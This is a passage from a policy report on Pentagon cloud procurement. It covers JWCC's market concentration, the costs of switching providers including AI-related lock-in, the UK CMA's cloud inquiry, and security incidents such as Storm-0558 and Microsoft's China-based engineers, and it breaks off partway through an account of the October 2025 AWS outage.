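The two figures almost certainly measure different things. An obligation is money the government has legally committed so far. The value of an awarded order normally includes everything the government might spend on it, including in future years that it has not yet funded and may never use. If the Army places an order worth up to $30 million over five years and commits $6 million for the first year, the order adds $30 million to total awards and $6 million to total obligations. Secret orders could widen the gap if officials count them and a commercial tracker has no access to them. Obligations are the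 better guide to how much business each company has received, though they are not the same as money paid.

Regulators often judge how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. Washington Technology gives only a combined figure for Google and Oracle, so the calculation below assumes an even split.

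| Supplier | Obligated | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $564 million | 55% | 3,025 |
| Microsoft | $291 million | 28% | 784 |
| Google | about $87 million (assumed) | 8.5% | 72 |
| Oracle | about $87 million (assumed) | 8.5% | 72 |
| Total | about $1.03 billion | 100% | about 3,950 |

The assumption makes little difference, because the index would be about 4,100 even if one of the two had the whole 17 percent. Either way, JWCC is about as concentrated as a market with two and a half equal suppliers. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, although the guidelines cover whole markets and JWCC is a single contract.

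The index also leaves out a lot of spending. Orders for secret programmes may be missing from the data, and the intelligence agencies buy through C2E. The Army and Air Force have their own arrangements for buying cloud services. Much of the military's Microsoft office software comes through resellers on other contracts. When a contractor sells the Pentagon a finished tool that runs on AWS, the payment goes to the contractor, and the index doesn't show Amazon's share.

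JWCC's figures also exclude civilian agencies, some of which have large cloud contracts. In September 2026 Google won a Department of Homeland Security cloud contract worth up to $876 million, according to *Google Public Sector Lands $876M DHS Cumulus Cloud Contract* (Edwards, 2026). That ceiling is about five times the amount obligated to Google and Oracle together through JWCC, but the department may never spend that much.

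Within the Pentagon, the missing items probably favour AWS and Microsoft, so the true concentration may be higher, though no public data can confirm this. The index is also based only on dollars, so it measures concentration rather than dependence.

### The successor: Core and Premier

DISA planned to replace JWCC with a similar contract called JWCC Next, and Hale expected to ask for bids in early 2026. Units had told DISA that they also wanted software from smaller companies, and DISA had already changed JWCC to let them buy from a third-party marketplace. In May 2026, DISA expanded its plan for JWCC Next and renamed it the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace. According to a DISA notice (2026), the new marketplace will cover all approved cloud services, "not limited to the current hyperscalers".

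In practice DISA has split it into two contracts. The Core contract is the direct successor to JWCC and covers the first tier, the hyperscalers. The Premier contract covers the other two tiers. The second tier is for finished software, platforms and what DISA calls "non-hyperscale infrastructure-as-a-service", which means computing rented from smaller cloud companies. The third is for "commercial innovators and small businesses".

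DISA asked for bids on Core in early September 2026, with a deadline of 6 October. The contract has a ceiling of $21.6 billion and lasts five years, with an option for five more. Only US-based hyperscale providers may bid, and DISA intends to choose several (Edwards 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). The winners must offer services at every classification level, including AI and data analysis. They must also let the Pentagon move data and applications out in standard formats. AFCEA's conference report named IBM as an example of a Core supplier, so there could be a fifth company this time. DISA does not appear to have announced any winners by early December.

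Spread over the full term, the new ceiling comes to $2.2 billion a year, compared with $1 billion a year for JEDI. The ceiling is a poor guide to future spending, though, because in almost four years JWCC's obligations have reached only about 11 percent of its $9 billion limit.

Premier is further behind. In June DISA's director of hosting, Jefferson Marshall, wanted to issue both sets of tender documents at around the same time so that the contracts would start together. DISA now expects to ask for Premier bids in the first quarter of 2027 and choose winners in the third. The hyperscalers could get their new contracts months before smaller companies do.

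### Choice where large models run

JWCC gives the Pentagon a wider choice of cloud hosts than JEDI would have, and not all hosts offer the same AI models. Under JEDI, most military data would have sat in one company's cloud, and a unit that wanted a model from elsewhere would have needed a separate contract and a way to move its data there. JWCC lets such a unit place an order with another host.

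The new marketplace will do less for this layer. Most of the companies Premier admits will probably sell software and, like FedRAMP's newcomers, run much of it on a hyperscaler's machines. The companies that signed AI agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026 also need somewhere to run their models.

Premier's tier for smaller infrastructure companies could change this. A company that specializes in renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, could in principle use it to sell computing power directly to the military. It would first need security approval, and FedRAMP's faster route is not yet open to it. For secret work, it would also have to build a classified region before it had any orders to pay for the construction. A few well-funded companies might take that risk, but they are very unlikely to be running large models on secret data under Premier before late 2027.

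The contracting officer's point about pooled data also applies to the arrangement the Pentagon chose. A large model is most useful to an agency when it can search the agency's own records. If those records are in AWS and the model is available only on Azure, the agency has to move the data, connect the two clouds or use a different model.

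## Why several suppliers did not end lock-in

JWCC lets a military unit choose among four companies, but the choice is most useful before the unit has built anything. Once its application runs on AWS, the unit can still place its next order with Google, but moving the application there could take months. Commercial customers are in much the same position. According to Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report*, cloud companies compete mainly for customers who are moving to the cloud for the first time.

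### What a customer has to move or replace

The most visible cost of leaving is the egress fee, which a cloud company charges for each gigabyte a customer takes out. A customer that leaves completely pays it once on all its stored data, but one that splits its work between two clouds may pay it every day, because programs on one cloud keep retrieving data from the other.

A program that uses an ordinary database can run almost anywhere, but one that relies on a cloud company's proprietary services usually costs more to move. Each company sells its own databases, message queues and search tools, which save customers a lot of maintenance but have different commands and limits on each cloud. To move a program that uses them, developers have to find near equivalents, change the code and test it again.

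Every cloud also has an identity system that controls what people and programs may read or change. A large agency may have written thousands of access rules in its provider's format. Engineers can't simply copy these rules to another cloud, because clouds divide up permissions differently, and a mistake can lock out staff or expose data.

Other obstacles to switching have little to do with code. A software licence the agency already owns may not be valid on another company's cloud, or may cost more there. Administrators who know Azure well need time to become equally good at AWS. The agency also needs a new security approval. It can inherit the new host's controls, but it has to document and test its own again.

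AI adds some newer ways for an agency to become locked in. An agency can fine-tune a model by training it further on the agency's own examples, for example so that it writes reports in the house format. If the model is proprietary, the adjusted weights normally stay with the host. The agency can take its examples to another supplier, but it has to pay for the training again and check the results.

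Prompts, the standing instructions an application sends with each request, are easy to copy. But staff have usually adjusted the wording by trial and error to suit one model, and another model may respond differently. Test suites, collections of questions with known good answers, are also easy to copy, but someone still has to rerun them and study the failures. On a secret network, that person needs a clearance.

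Agents are probably the hardest to move. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. If the agency builds one with the host's own toolkit, the agent's permissions, record of earlier steps and links to other systems all depend on that host.

Some of these ties are to the model's developer rather than the cloud host. An agency that uses Claude on AWS can keep its prompts if it moves to another approved cloud that offers Claude, but it has to rework them if it switches to another developer's model, even on AWS.

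Rapid AI development may weaken these ties slightly. An agency that meets the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models has to retest its prompts several times a year anyway, and it can run the same tests on a competitor's model with little extra work.

### When a cheaper rival is worth it

On cost alone, switching suppliers is worthwhile only if the customer saves more over the life of the new contract than it spends on switching. The break-even discount is the cost of switching divided by what the customer would have paid its old supplier over the same period.

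In this invented example, an agency pays its cloud company $12 million a year, stores 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) of data and runs 40 applications. To switch companies, it has to rewrite each application, which takes six person-months at $20,000 per person-month. It also pays for both clouds for nine months, because it can't turn off the old system until it trusts the new one.

| Cost of switching | Calculation | Amount | Share of total |
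|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the data out | 5 million GB × $0.05 | $250,000 | under 2% |
| Rewriting the applications | 40 × 6 × $20,000 | $4.8 million | 34% |
| Running both clouds | 9 × $1 million | $9 million | 64% |
| Total | | $14.05 million | 100% |

The agency would have paid its old supplier $60 million over five years, so the rival must be about 23.4 percent cheaper ($14.05 million divided by $60 million) for the agency to break even. Abolishing the data fee would lower that break-even discount only to 23.0 percent.

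How long the lower prices last matters much more. If the agency could count on them for only two years, as it might near the end of a contract like JWCC, the rival would have to be 59 percent cheaper to make switching worthwhile.

The example leaves out retraining, licences, security approval and all the AI work, so a real move could easily cost more. But an agency can start with the applications that are cheapest to rewrite and leave the rest where they are.

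By the same arithmetic, the existing supplier has some power over price. A rival that charged 23 percent less would collect about $46 million over the five years, so the existing supplier's $60 million is about 31 percent more. It could charge this agency up to that much more than a rival without making it worthwhile to leave. In practice, the supplier doesn't know the exact figure, and it also has to compete for the agency's new work, which it wants.

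Public budgets also make switching harder. The agency would need roughly twice its normal cloud budget in the year of the move, and the savings would come later. Oracle told Britain's competition regulator that the law may not allow government agencies to accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain, according to the CMA's *Appendix K*. Oracle would benefit if more customers switched, but the problem exists wherever a legislature approves budgets one year at a time.

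### What the British inquiry measured

The best measurements of how often customers switch cloud providers come from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which took over the investigation of the cloud market from Ofcom. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) reported that less than 1 percent of customers switch each year.

To measure switching, the CMA's analysts collected customer lists from AWS, Microsoft and Google, leaving out anyone who spent less than about $1,000 a year. They looked for customers whose spending with one company had fallen by 85 percent within a year, then searched for the same names on the other two lists. They counted a customer as having switched if its spending there had risen by at least 60 percent of the amount it had cut. In 2022 only 41 of 47,031 customers met this test, and the spending they moved was 0.13 percent of the three companies' revenue, according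 to the CMA's *Appendix H*.

The method can't detect moves to Oracle or IBM, moves by customers whose names differed too much between lists, or migrations that took several years. The last gap matters for government because large customers with complicated systems are the most likely to move slowly. The CMA accepted that its figures were probably too low and treated them as a rough guide. But even a switching rate ten times its 2022 figure would have been under 1 percent.

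Low switching doesn't prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay. The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* reported the suppliers' view that they lead because of their scale, security and low costs. But the CMA also had evidence that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. If customers could switch easily, competition should have reduced those returns. The high cost of building data centres could also explain part of them, and the CMA blamed both that cost and the difficulty of switching.

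The companies argued hardest over egress fees. The CMA calculated what British customers would have paid at list prices to take out all their data once. It didn't want to rely on what customers had paid, because a fee high enough to stop people moving would produce very little revenue. The average was between 0 and 5 percent of annual spending in each year of a three-year contract, according to the CMA's *Appendix M*. The published version gives only ranges, to protect the companies' data.

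Microsoft and AWS objected that many customers negotiate discounts. They also wanted the average to give more weight to big spenders, which would have lowered it. AWS added that real customers don't always move everything. Oracle, by contrast, objected that a small percentage can still mean a bill of $10 million, enough to deter a customer. The CMA kept its method, partly because some of its other choices made the fees look too small. For example, it had compared the fees with each customer's whole cloud bill, although they matter mostly for data-heavy work.

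Either way, these fees are a small part of the cost for most customers. The invented agency's $250,000 is about 2 percent of one year's bill, within the CMA's range.

Switching fees were already falling because Google, AWS and Microsoft had introduced free exit programmes in early 2024. They did so in response to the EU's Data Act, which bans switching charges completely from 12 January 2027. According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, customers had 60 days to finish moving, and Microsoft's customers had to cancel every Azure subscription before they could claim the money back. The programmes covered transfers over the internet, so it is unclear how they would help an agency leaving an air-gapped region.

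The technical barriers were harder to measure. Customers told the CMA that different interfaces, login methods and development platforms put them off using several clouds, as Tech Monitor reported. CCP, a competition research centre at the University of East Anglia, argued that regulators should have evidence of widespread technical problems before they intervene. According to the CMA's *Appendix W*, AWS argued that the proposed remedies would not remove barriers inherent in the technology, and could reduce choice and innovation. AWS has a point, because the differences between clouds are partly what customers pay for, but customers who value a service can still find it expensive to leave.

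The inquiry recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let the CMA impose binding rules on them. On 25 March 2026 the board chose voluntary steps for their cloud services instead. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers who move even one service. They also agreed to charge lower fees for regular transfers between clouds and to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

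The CMA's board wanted quick results and kept the option of binding rules. Kirkwood (2026), in *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*, described how critics noticed that the board had departed from its own inquiry's advice. The voluntary commitments mostly reduce the costs that were already smallest. Reuters reported in *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) that the CMA concluded in October that AWS and Microsoft could do more about the remaining barriers. A month later, the CMA was still asking developers about identity systems and how easily they could switch.

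### Licences that favour one cloud

The CMA made no such progress on Microsoft's software licences. Its inquiry found that AWS and Google sometimes pay Microsoft more for products such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database than some of Microsoft's own cloud customers pay. Customers who already own licences mostly can't use them on AWS or Google. They use some of these products far more on Azure than on the other two clouds, and the CMA concluded that licensing was at least part of the reason.

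By March 2026 the CMA's board had seen no "material progress" on this and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software. On 16 October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that field. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), and any binding rules on licences would come after that.

American auditors have found similar problems inside government. In GAO's *DOD Software Licenses* (2023), officials from three parts of the Pentagon said restrictive software licences generally affected the cost of cloud services and their choice of provider. Some software companies charge extra when a customer runs their products on another company's cloud.

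A year later, GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2024) covered six civilian agencies, and officials at five of them reported such effects. FedScoop reported that four software companies had made three agencies that already owned licences for use in their own buildings buy them again for the cloud. The Office of Personnel Management had consolidated its applications with one cloud company and "effectively locked itself into that cloud service provider". GAO relied on officials' accounts from a small number of agencies, so its audits show that the problem exists but can't show how common it is.

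The Pentagon is now buying more of its software licences in bulk. In May 2026 it signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $9.69 billion, and in July one with Oracle worth up to $6.99 billion over ten years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle wins Pentagon software deal worth up to $7bn*). Their combined ceiling is almost twice JWCC's. The sensible aim is to stop paying several times for the same software. But if software is cheaper to run on its maker's own cloud, buying it in bulk also gives that company an advantage when a unit later chooses a cloud host.

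### Free and discounted offers

A supplier can also make its products cheaper to adopt. In August 2021, after a Russian espionage campaign had reached several federal agencies, Microsoft promised the government $150 million in technical help. It also gave agencies its more expensive security tools free for a limited period and sent consultants to install them.

ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft's free offer had a commercial purpose. Former employees said that agencies would find the tools too troublesome to replace when the free period ended, and would start paying for them. Microsoft replied that it had been answering an urgent government request and that agencies had no obligation to buy. Both accounts can be true, since the agencies got better protection when they badly needed it, and many then had a good reason to keep the product.

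GSA has since made discounts a policy. Its OneGov programme, launched in April 2025, negotiates prices for the whole federal government rather than agency by agency. Under an agreement announced that September, agencies with Microsoft's top office licence could use the company's Copilot AI assistant free for up to a year. GSA estimated that the whole Microsoft agreement could save $3.1 billion in its first year, though the saving depends on how many agencies take part and what they would have bought otherwise. AWS offered up to $1 billion in credits through 2028. OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, and Google charged 47 cents for its Gemini service through 2026.

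Those AI prices are clearly introductory. While prices are low, staff write prompts, connect the assistant to their files and get used to it, which makes it harder to leave. Microsoft also gives Copilot free to agencies that had already bought the licence that includes its advanced security tools, so one offer helps to sell the next.

In June 2026, AWS offered the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, according to Konkel's (2026) *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. That is about as much as the Pentagon had obligated to all four JWCC companies by September. The agencies can spend the credits only with AWS, so other clouds have to match them or offer something much better.

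Suppose AWS had given the invented agency $6 million in credits before the agency built its 40 applications. Leaving would still cost $14.05 million, so AWS could later charge it up to $2.8 million a year more than a rival for five years. In the worst case, the agency would end up about $8 million behind, even after counting the credits. It could avoid much of that loss by fixing the later prices in advance, or by spending the credits on work that is easy to move.

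The CMA found that credits in the commercial market were not harming competition, though they could if they grew or changed in scope. It reached a similar view on discounts for customers who promise to spend a certain amount, because rivals could still compete profitably. But smaller cloud companies may be unable to match the credits, and a billion dollars for one group of agencies is a very large offer.

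### What containers and open interfaces remove

Engineers often reply that modern software is portable. A container packages a program with the supporting files it needs, so it runs much the same way on any cloud with standard container software. Kubernetes, a free system for managing large numbers of containers, is available on all the main clouds. Many AI services also accept requests in a common format, so a programmer can sometimes switch models by editing a few lines of code. AWS and Microsoft have started to support shared standards for connecting AI agents to tools and to each other.

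These tools do help, but they help with some costs much more than others.

| Cost of leaving | What standard containers and interfaces change |
|---|---|
| Moving data out | Nothing, because the amount of data is the same |
| Rewriting applications | A lot for the program itself, much less for the host's own databases and other services |
| Identity rules | Common login standards help, but engineers still have to rewrite permissions |
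| Licences | Nothing |
| Staff skills | Some knowledge carries over |
| Security approval | Little, because the new host's controls still differ |
| Running both clouds | Less time if testing goes well |
| AI systems | Easier to connect another model, but staff still have to adjust prompts and repeat any fine-tuning |

If containers had removed all the rewriting in the invented example, the break-even discount would fall from 23 percent to about 15 percent, but the agency would still be paying for two clouds for nine months. Cutting that period to three months, with no change to the rewriting, would lower the discount slightly more, to about 13 percent.

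An agency that keeps its systems portable by using only the services every cloud offers gives up many of the ones that made a hyperscaler attractive, and its own staff have to run the replacements. This extra work is much easier to justify for a system the agency expects to keep for twenty years than for a small application that may never move, where it could cost more than lock-in would.

AI coding agents could change these sums more than containers have. In March 2026 the CMA expected them to reduce the effort of switching "at least to a degree", and they have improved since. Coding agents can translate code and access rules from one cloud's format to another's and write the tests. If they halved both the rewriting and the time spent running on two clouds, the invented agency would need a discount of only about 12 percent. An agency with secret systems would first have to get the coding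 agents approved for its own network, and its officials would still have to sign the new security approval.

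## 2023 to 2026: intrusions through a shared supplier

An agency that can't easily leave a cloud company also remains exposed to that company's security mistakes. Many of the company's systems serve all its customers, so an intruder who takes over one may reach every agency that depends on it.

The most important shared system is the one that handles logins. When an employee signs in, the cloud company's identity system checks the password and issues a token, a small piece of data that the employee's browser shows to the email service or the AI assistant so that the employee doesn't have to enter the password again. The identity system signs each token with a secret number called a signing key, and the other services check the signature. Anyone who steals the key can forge a valid token for any employee without knowing a password. If one key covers every customer, the thief can forge tokens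 for employees of all of them.

Support engineers are another shared route. They repair the machines underneath everyone's work, so they have powers that an agency's own staff don't have.

AI makes logins more useful to an intruder. An assistant that can search an agency's files can normally open any file its user is allowed to open, so an intruder with a forged login credential could ask it for the sensitive files. No public case of this has involved a government system, but the weakness that would allow it has already exposed government email.

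### The stolen key

In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest account. The board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, tied the group to Chinese state espionage.

The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as those used for private email. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023 because Microsoft had stopped replacing consumer keys. It had replaced them by hand until a large outage linked to that process in 2021. Microsoft had automated key replacement only for business accounts, and it had no alarm to alert staff when a key was too old.

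Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how a key meant only for consumer accounts could give access to government mailboxes. In 2018 the company began publishing a single list of the details needed to check both consumer and business signatures, because customers wanted applications that accepted both kinds of account. Programs using this list had to check that a signature was genuine and that its key was the right kind for the account, but Microsoft's standard code library checked only the signature. When the email developers switched to the list in 2022, they assumed that the library did both checks. As a result, the email service would accept a consumer signature on a pass to a government mailbox.

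The intruders could now forge a token in anyone's name, present it to the web version of Outlook and download that person's mail. According to the board, they could have opened almost any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The key could also have worked on other applications that relied on Microsoft's logins, including some made by other companies. Microsoft was confident, based on its logs, that the group used the key only for email.

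Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said the key had probably ended up in a crash dump, a snapshot that a computer saves when a program fails, and that the group had found it through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised it had no such file, and told the board so in November, but didn't correct its public account until March 2024. It still thinks the key left its secure system by mistake. The engineer had come from Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had infected the engineer's computer before the purchase. This is plausible, but Microsoft has no direct evidence for it, so it can't be sure it has blocked the route the group used.

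### A customer noticed first

The State Department discovered the intrusion. On 15 June its security staff saw unusual access to its email, and the next day an alert they had built, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert flagged applications that opened mailboxes in abnormal ways. It had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and called Microsoft.

Microsoft first assumed that someone had stolen passwords or infected devices, and it took ten days to work out that the intruders were making their own tokens. After Microsoft cancelled the key, the group went back to phishing, which suggests that the fix worked.

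The State Department's alert depended on a detailed log that came only with one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence and learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft first said that the group had taken Commerce's data on 21 June, but later found that the group had been inside since 6 June. Commerce couldn't fully investigate on its own because Microsoft had never collected the detailed logs for it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same problem and, on Microsoft's early advice, also spent two days collecting victims' devices to look for stolen tokens that weren't there.

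The group got into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the secretary of state visited Beijing. Microsoft thinks they kept the number of targets small to avoid detection, so many more agencies were exposed than were broken into.

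### The board's verdict and Microsoft's response

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board's strongest evidence was a comparison with the other large cloud companies, which had rebuilt their login systems after earlier attacks on such systems.

| Safeguard | Who used it | What it would have changed in 2023 |
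|---|---|---|
| A record of every token issued, which services check before they accept one | Google, where possible | The email service would have rejected the forged tokens |
| Frequent, automatic replacement of keys | Google, where possible | The 2016 key would have stopped working years earlier |
| Separate keys for each customer or user | AWS and Oracle | One stolen key would have exposed far fewer accounts |
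| A signature tied to each request | AWS and Oracle | Investigators would have wasted less time looking for stolen tokens |

The board learned about these safeguards mainly from the companies that use them, and it didn't test how thoroughly those companies apply them. Still, the comparison shows that Microsoft chose its design and that a company of its size could have built a safer one.

Between 24 June and 3 July 2023 Microsoft cancelled the key, corrected the missing check, replaced its other signing keys and improved its monitoring. That November it began a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. By the time the board reported, Microsoft had also stopped charging extra for detailed logs. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, saw "significant effort" by the company to improve its foundations. Rob Joyce sat on the board as the National Security Agency's cybersecurity director,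 so his assessment is better evidence than Microsoft's own assurances. But the board also pointed to a separate intrusion, disclosed by Microsoft in January 2024, in which Russian intelligence accessed the company's internal email and some of its source code.

Several of the board's 25 recommendations concerned the government. The board wanted the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to check every year which safeguards the large cloud companies use and publish the results. It also wanted FedRAMP to be able to call special reviews of services it had already approved. The Trump administration has since disbanded the board, so it can't follow up on any of these recommendations.

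### Engineers in China, escorts in America

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had helped maintain the Pentagon's Microsoft cloud for nearly a decade. Pentagon rules allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to handle sensitive data, but Microsoft relied on engineers in China, India and Europe. One of its managers, Indy Crowley, recalled that Pentagon officials had raised the idea of hiring Americans to do the maintenance directly. He thought that would make the cloud too expensive. Microsoft instead had contractors hire Americans with security clearances, whom it called "digital escorts", to supervise the foreign engineers.

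In a typical job, an engineer in China took on a repair request, met an escort on a video call, briefly described the work and sent the necessary commands. The escort then pasted them into the government's system. Because the engineer never touched that system directly, Microsoft could say that foreign staff had no access.

The escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. One contractor, Insight Global, advertised the job at $18 an hour, requiring a clearance but treating technical skill as only desirable. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if a harmful program had an innocent name like "fix_servers.sh", the escorts "would have no idea". Federal guidance had required escorts for repair staff inside government buildings to be technically qualified.

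In its defence, Microsoft cited other protections, including automated checks of code, an internal approval step and training. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president, said audit logs kept the remaining risk "minimal". Erickson also thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. These protections are real, but audit logs mostly help after the damage is done, and only if someone who understands the commands reads them.

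The arrangement covered data at IL4 and IL5, which is sensitive but unclassified. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* referred to "classified networks", but that appears to be a mistake. ProPublica later reported that Microsoft had also used engineers in China to support cloud systems for the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments.

Government oversight had missed all this. When ProPublica first asked, a DISA spokesman couldn't find anyone who had heard of the escorts. A former Insight Global developer had complained in 2024, but DISA's inspector general passed the matter to management and closed the case. Microsoft says it told the government about the escorts, but it didn't mention China or foreign engineers in the security plan it gave the Pentagon in 2025, according to a copy ProPublica obtained. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief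 information officer under President Biden and a member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, said he "probably should have known about this."

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Pentagon work within days of the story. In August 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern, an outside audit of the programme and its code, and a separate investigation into whether the engineers had done any harm. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted him as reporting "initial findings", but these consisted only of a decision to end the practice. The use of escorts was a serious weakness, but nobody has shown that a spy exploited it. The investigation was still open in March 2026, and the Pentagon had published no evidence of sabotage or theft.

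In September 2025 the Pentagon barred personnel from adversarial countries from working on its clouds. Escorts supervising other foreign engineers must now understand the technology involved, and the supplier must log each command along with the names and countries of both the escort and the engineer, ProPublica reported. In December Congress put a ban into law in section 1692 of the annual defence act. It covers "direct or indirect access" by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to ProPublica. The word "indirect" matters because escorting was designed to give engineers indirect access. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes the ban as applying to citizens of those countries, which is a different test from where an engineer works.

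Engineers in India or Europe can still do the work under escort. Hegseth said in July that no foreign engineer should ever have access, but the Pentagon later said it might accept the risk, depending partly on the engineer's country. The September rules should make escorts much more useful if Microsoft can find enough people with both the skills and a clearance, who can earn far more than $18 an hour.

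### When the customer loses the key

A leak in 2026 exposed government accounts on Amazon's cloud through no fault of Amazon's. In May, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a CISA contractor had put the agency's passwords and cloud keys on a public web page, including administrators' keys to three CISA accounts on AWS GovCloud. According to Apostol, in *CISA Contractor Exposed AWS GovCloud Keys in Public GitHub Repository, Report Says*, the page had been up since November 2025, and the keys still worked for 48 hours after it came down.

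CISA said in July that it had taken "swift and comprehensive action" within moments of hearing about the leak (Asokan, 2026, *CISA Contractor Left AWS Admin Credentials Exposed On Public GitHub*). This claim is hard to reconcile with the 48 hours, or with KrebsOnSecurity's report a week later that the agency was still struggling to cancel the leaked credentials. CISA's review found no misuse outside the agency, according to the security company Aviatrix.

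CISA advises the rest of the government on security, and its mistake shows that even a careful supplier can't protect a customer that mishandles its own keys. The leaked keys were for CISA's own cloud accounts, whereas the key stolen from Microsoft could open the mailboxes of customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Agencies that ran their own servers

Moving off the shared cloud would not have kept intruders out. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, probably working for China, had stolen the personal records of more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for security clearances. The Office of Personnel Management had kept those records on its own systems. In 2020 Russian hackers got into several agencies through network software from SolarWinds that the agencies had installed themselves, then exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product.

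In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. The version in Microsoft's own cloud was not affected. The attackers could copy a server's cryptographic keys and use them to get back in after the owner installed the patch, so owners also had to replace the keys. The Energy Department was among the victims and said its wide use of Microsoft's cloud had limited the damage.

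In the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft could shut the group out of all 22 organisations by cancelling one key. In 2025 each SharePoint owner had to repair their own server, and some were bound to be slow. But an owner who was worried about SharePoint could unplug the server and search it for evidence, neither of which Commerce could do with Microsoft's email system.

The SharePoint attack also shows that leaving the cloud doesn't necessarily end dependence on one supplier. Agencies with separate servers were exposed together because they ran the same software.

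### Separating concentration from poor security

Suppose twenty agencies run their own email, and each has a 10 percent chance of a serious breach in any year. On average, two will be breached each year. If the breaches are independent, there is practically no chance that all twenty will be breached in the same year. Now suppose the agencies move to one cloud company that is much better at security and has only a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, but a breach there exposes everyone. The average falls from 2 exposed agencies a year to 0.4, but over ten years there is an 18 percent chance that all twenty will be exposed at once.

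| | Twenty separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach in a year | 10% for each agency | 2% for the supplier |
| Agencies exposed per year, on average | 2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that all are exposed together within ten years | almost none | 18% |

The shared system is five times safer on average, but its worst case is much worse. The worst case deserves extra weight for a government, because a foreign spy who can open every mailbox will choose the most valuable ones, as Storm-0558 did when it targeted officials who worked on China. The real probabilities are unknown, and the separate systems would not be fully independent if they all ran SharePoint.

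The 2016 key still worked and the escorts couldn't judge what they pasted because security was poor, but those mistakes exposed so many departments because the departments shared a supplier. A government can reduce that exposure without leaving the hyperscalers by insisting that they use separate keys for each customer and limit what any one engineer can reach. Buying from several cloud companies helps less if staff log in to all of them through one company's identity system. An agency that runs its AI on AWS but signs in through Microsoft is still exposed if Microsoft loses a signing key.

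### Why the cases say little about classified regions

All these cases involved unclassified systems, and they don't easily generalize to air-gapped regions. An attacker with a forged token for Microsoft's commercial email would have no way to use it there, and the escort arrangement would have violated the citizenship rule for staff of secret clouds.

A secret cloud could still have some of the same weaknesses, because a close copy of the commercial product could lack a security check, as Microsoft's email service did. An insider, or an intruder who had already found another way in, could exploit the flaw. Outsiders can't learn much from the lack of public reports, since a government would have good reasons not to disclose a breach of a secret cloud.

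Software updates also have to cross the air gap. Hegseth wanted to know whether the engineers in China had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". If any of their code went into products that Microsoft also supplies to classified regions, anything hidden in it could have reached those regions too.

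## 2024 to 2026: outages and attacks on data centres

A shared supplier can also fail without anyone breaking into its systems. In October 2025, a timing error in Amazon's software disrupted AWS services in northern Virginia for more than fourteen hours. Less than five months later, Iranian drones disabled AWS buildings in the Gulf.

### How a cloud is meant to survive faults

Disks, servers and power supplies fail all the time in a large data centre, so cloud companies keep spares of everything. Automatic health checks take broken machines out of service and send their traffic to working ones. The companies also divide each region into availability zones, which Tom's Hardware describes as physically separate data centres with their own power, cooling and networking. A customer that runs its program in several zones should stay online if one of them burns down. Cautious customers also keep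 a copy in another region.

Keeping copies in different places protects well against faults that hit one place at a time, but the copies still share some systems. One is the control plane, which starts machines and checks permissions. Another is name lookup (DNS), a directory that matches a service's name to the numerical address of a machine that provides it. If the entry is blank, programs can't find the service even though its machines are working. Automatic updates can also send the same mistake to every copy within minutes.

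### Northern Virginia, October 2025

The fault in Virginia began in the directory entry for DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many Amazon services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for where to send traffic, and a second, the Enactor, puts that plan into the directory. AWS ran an independent copy of the Enactor in each of three zones, so that losing one would not stop the updates.

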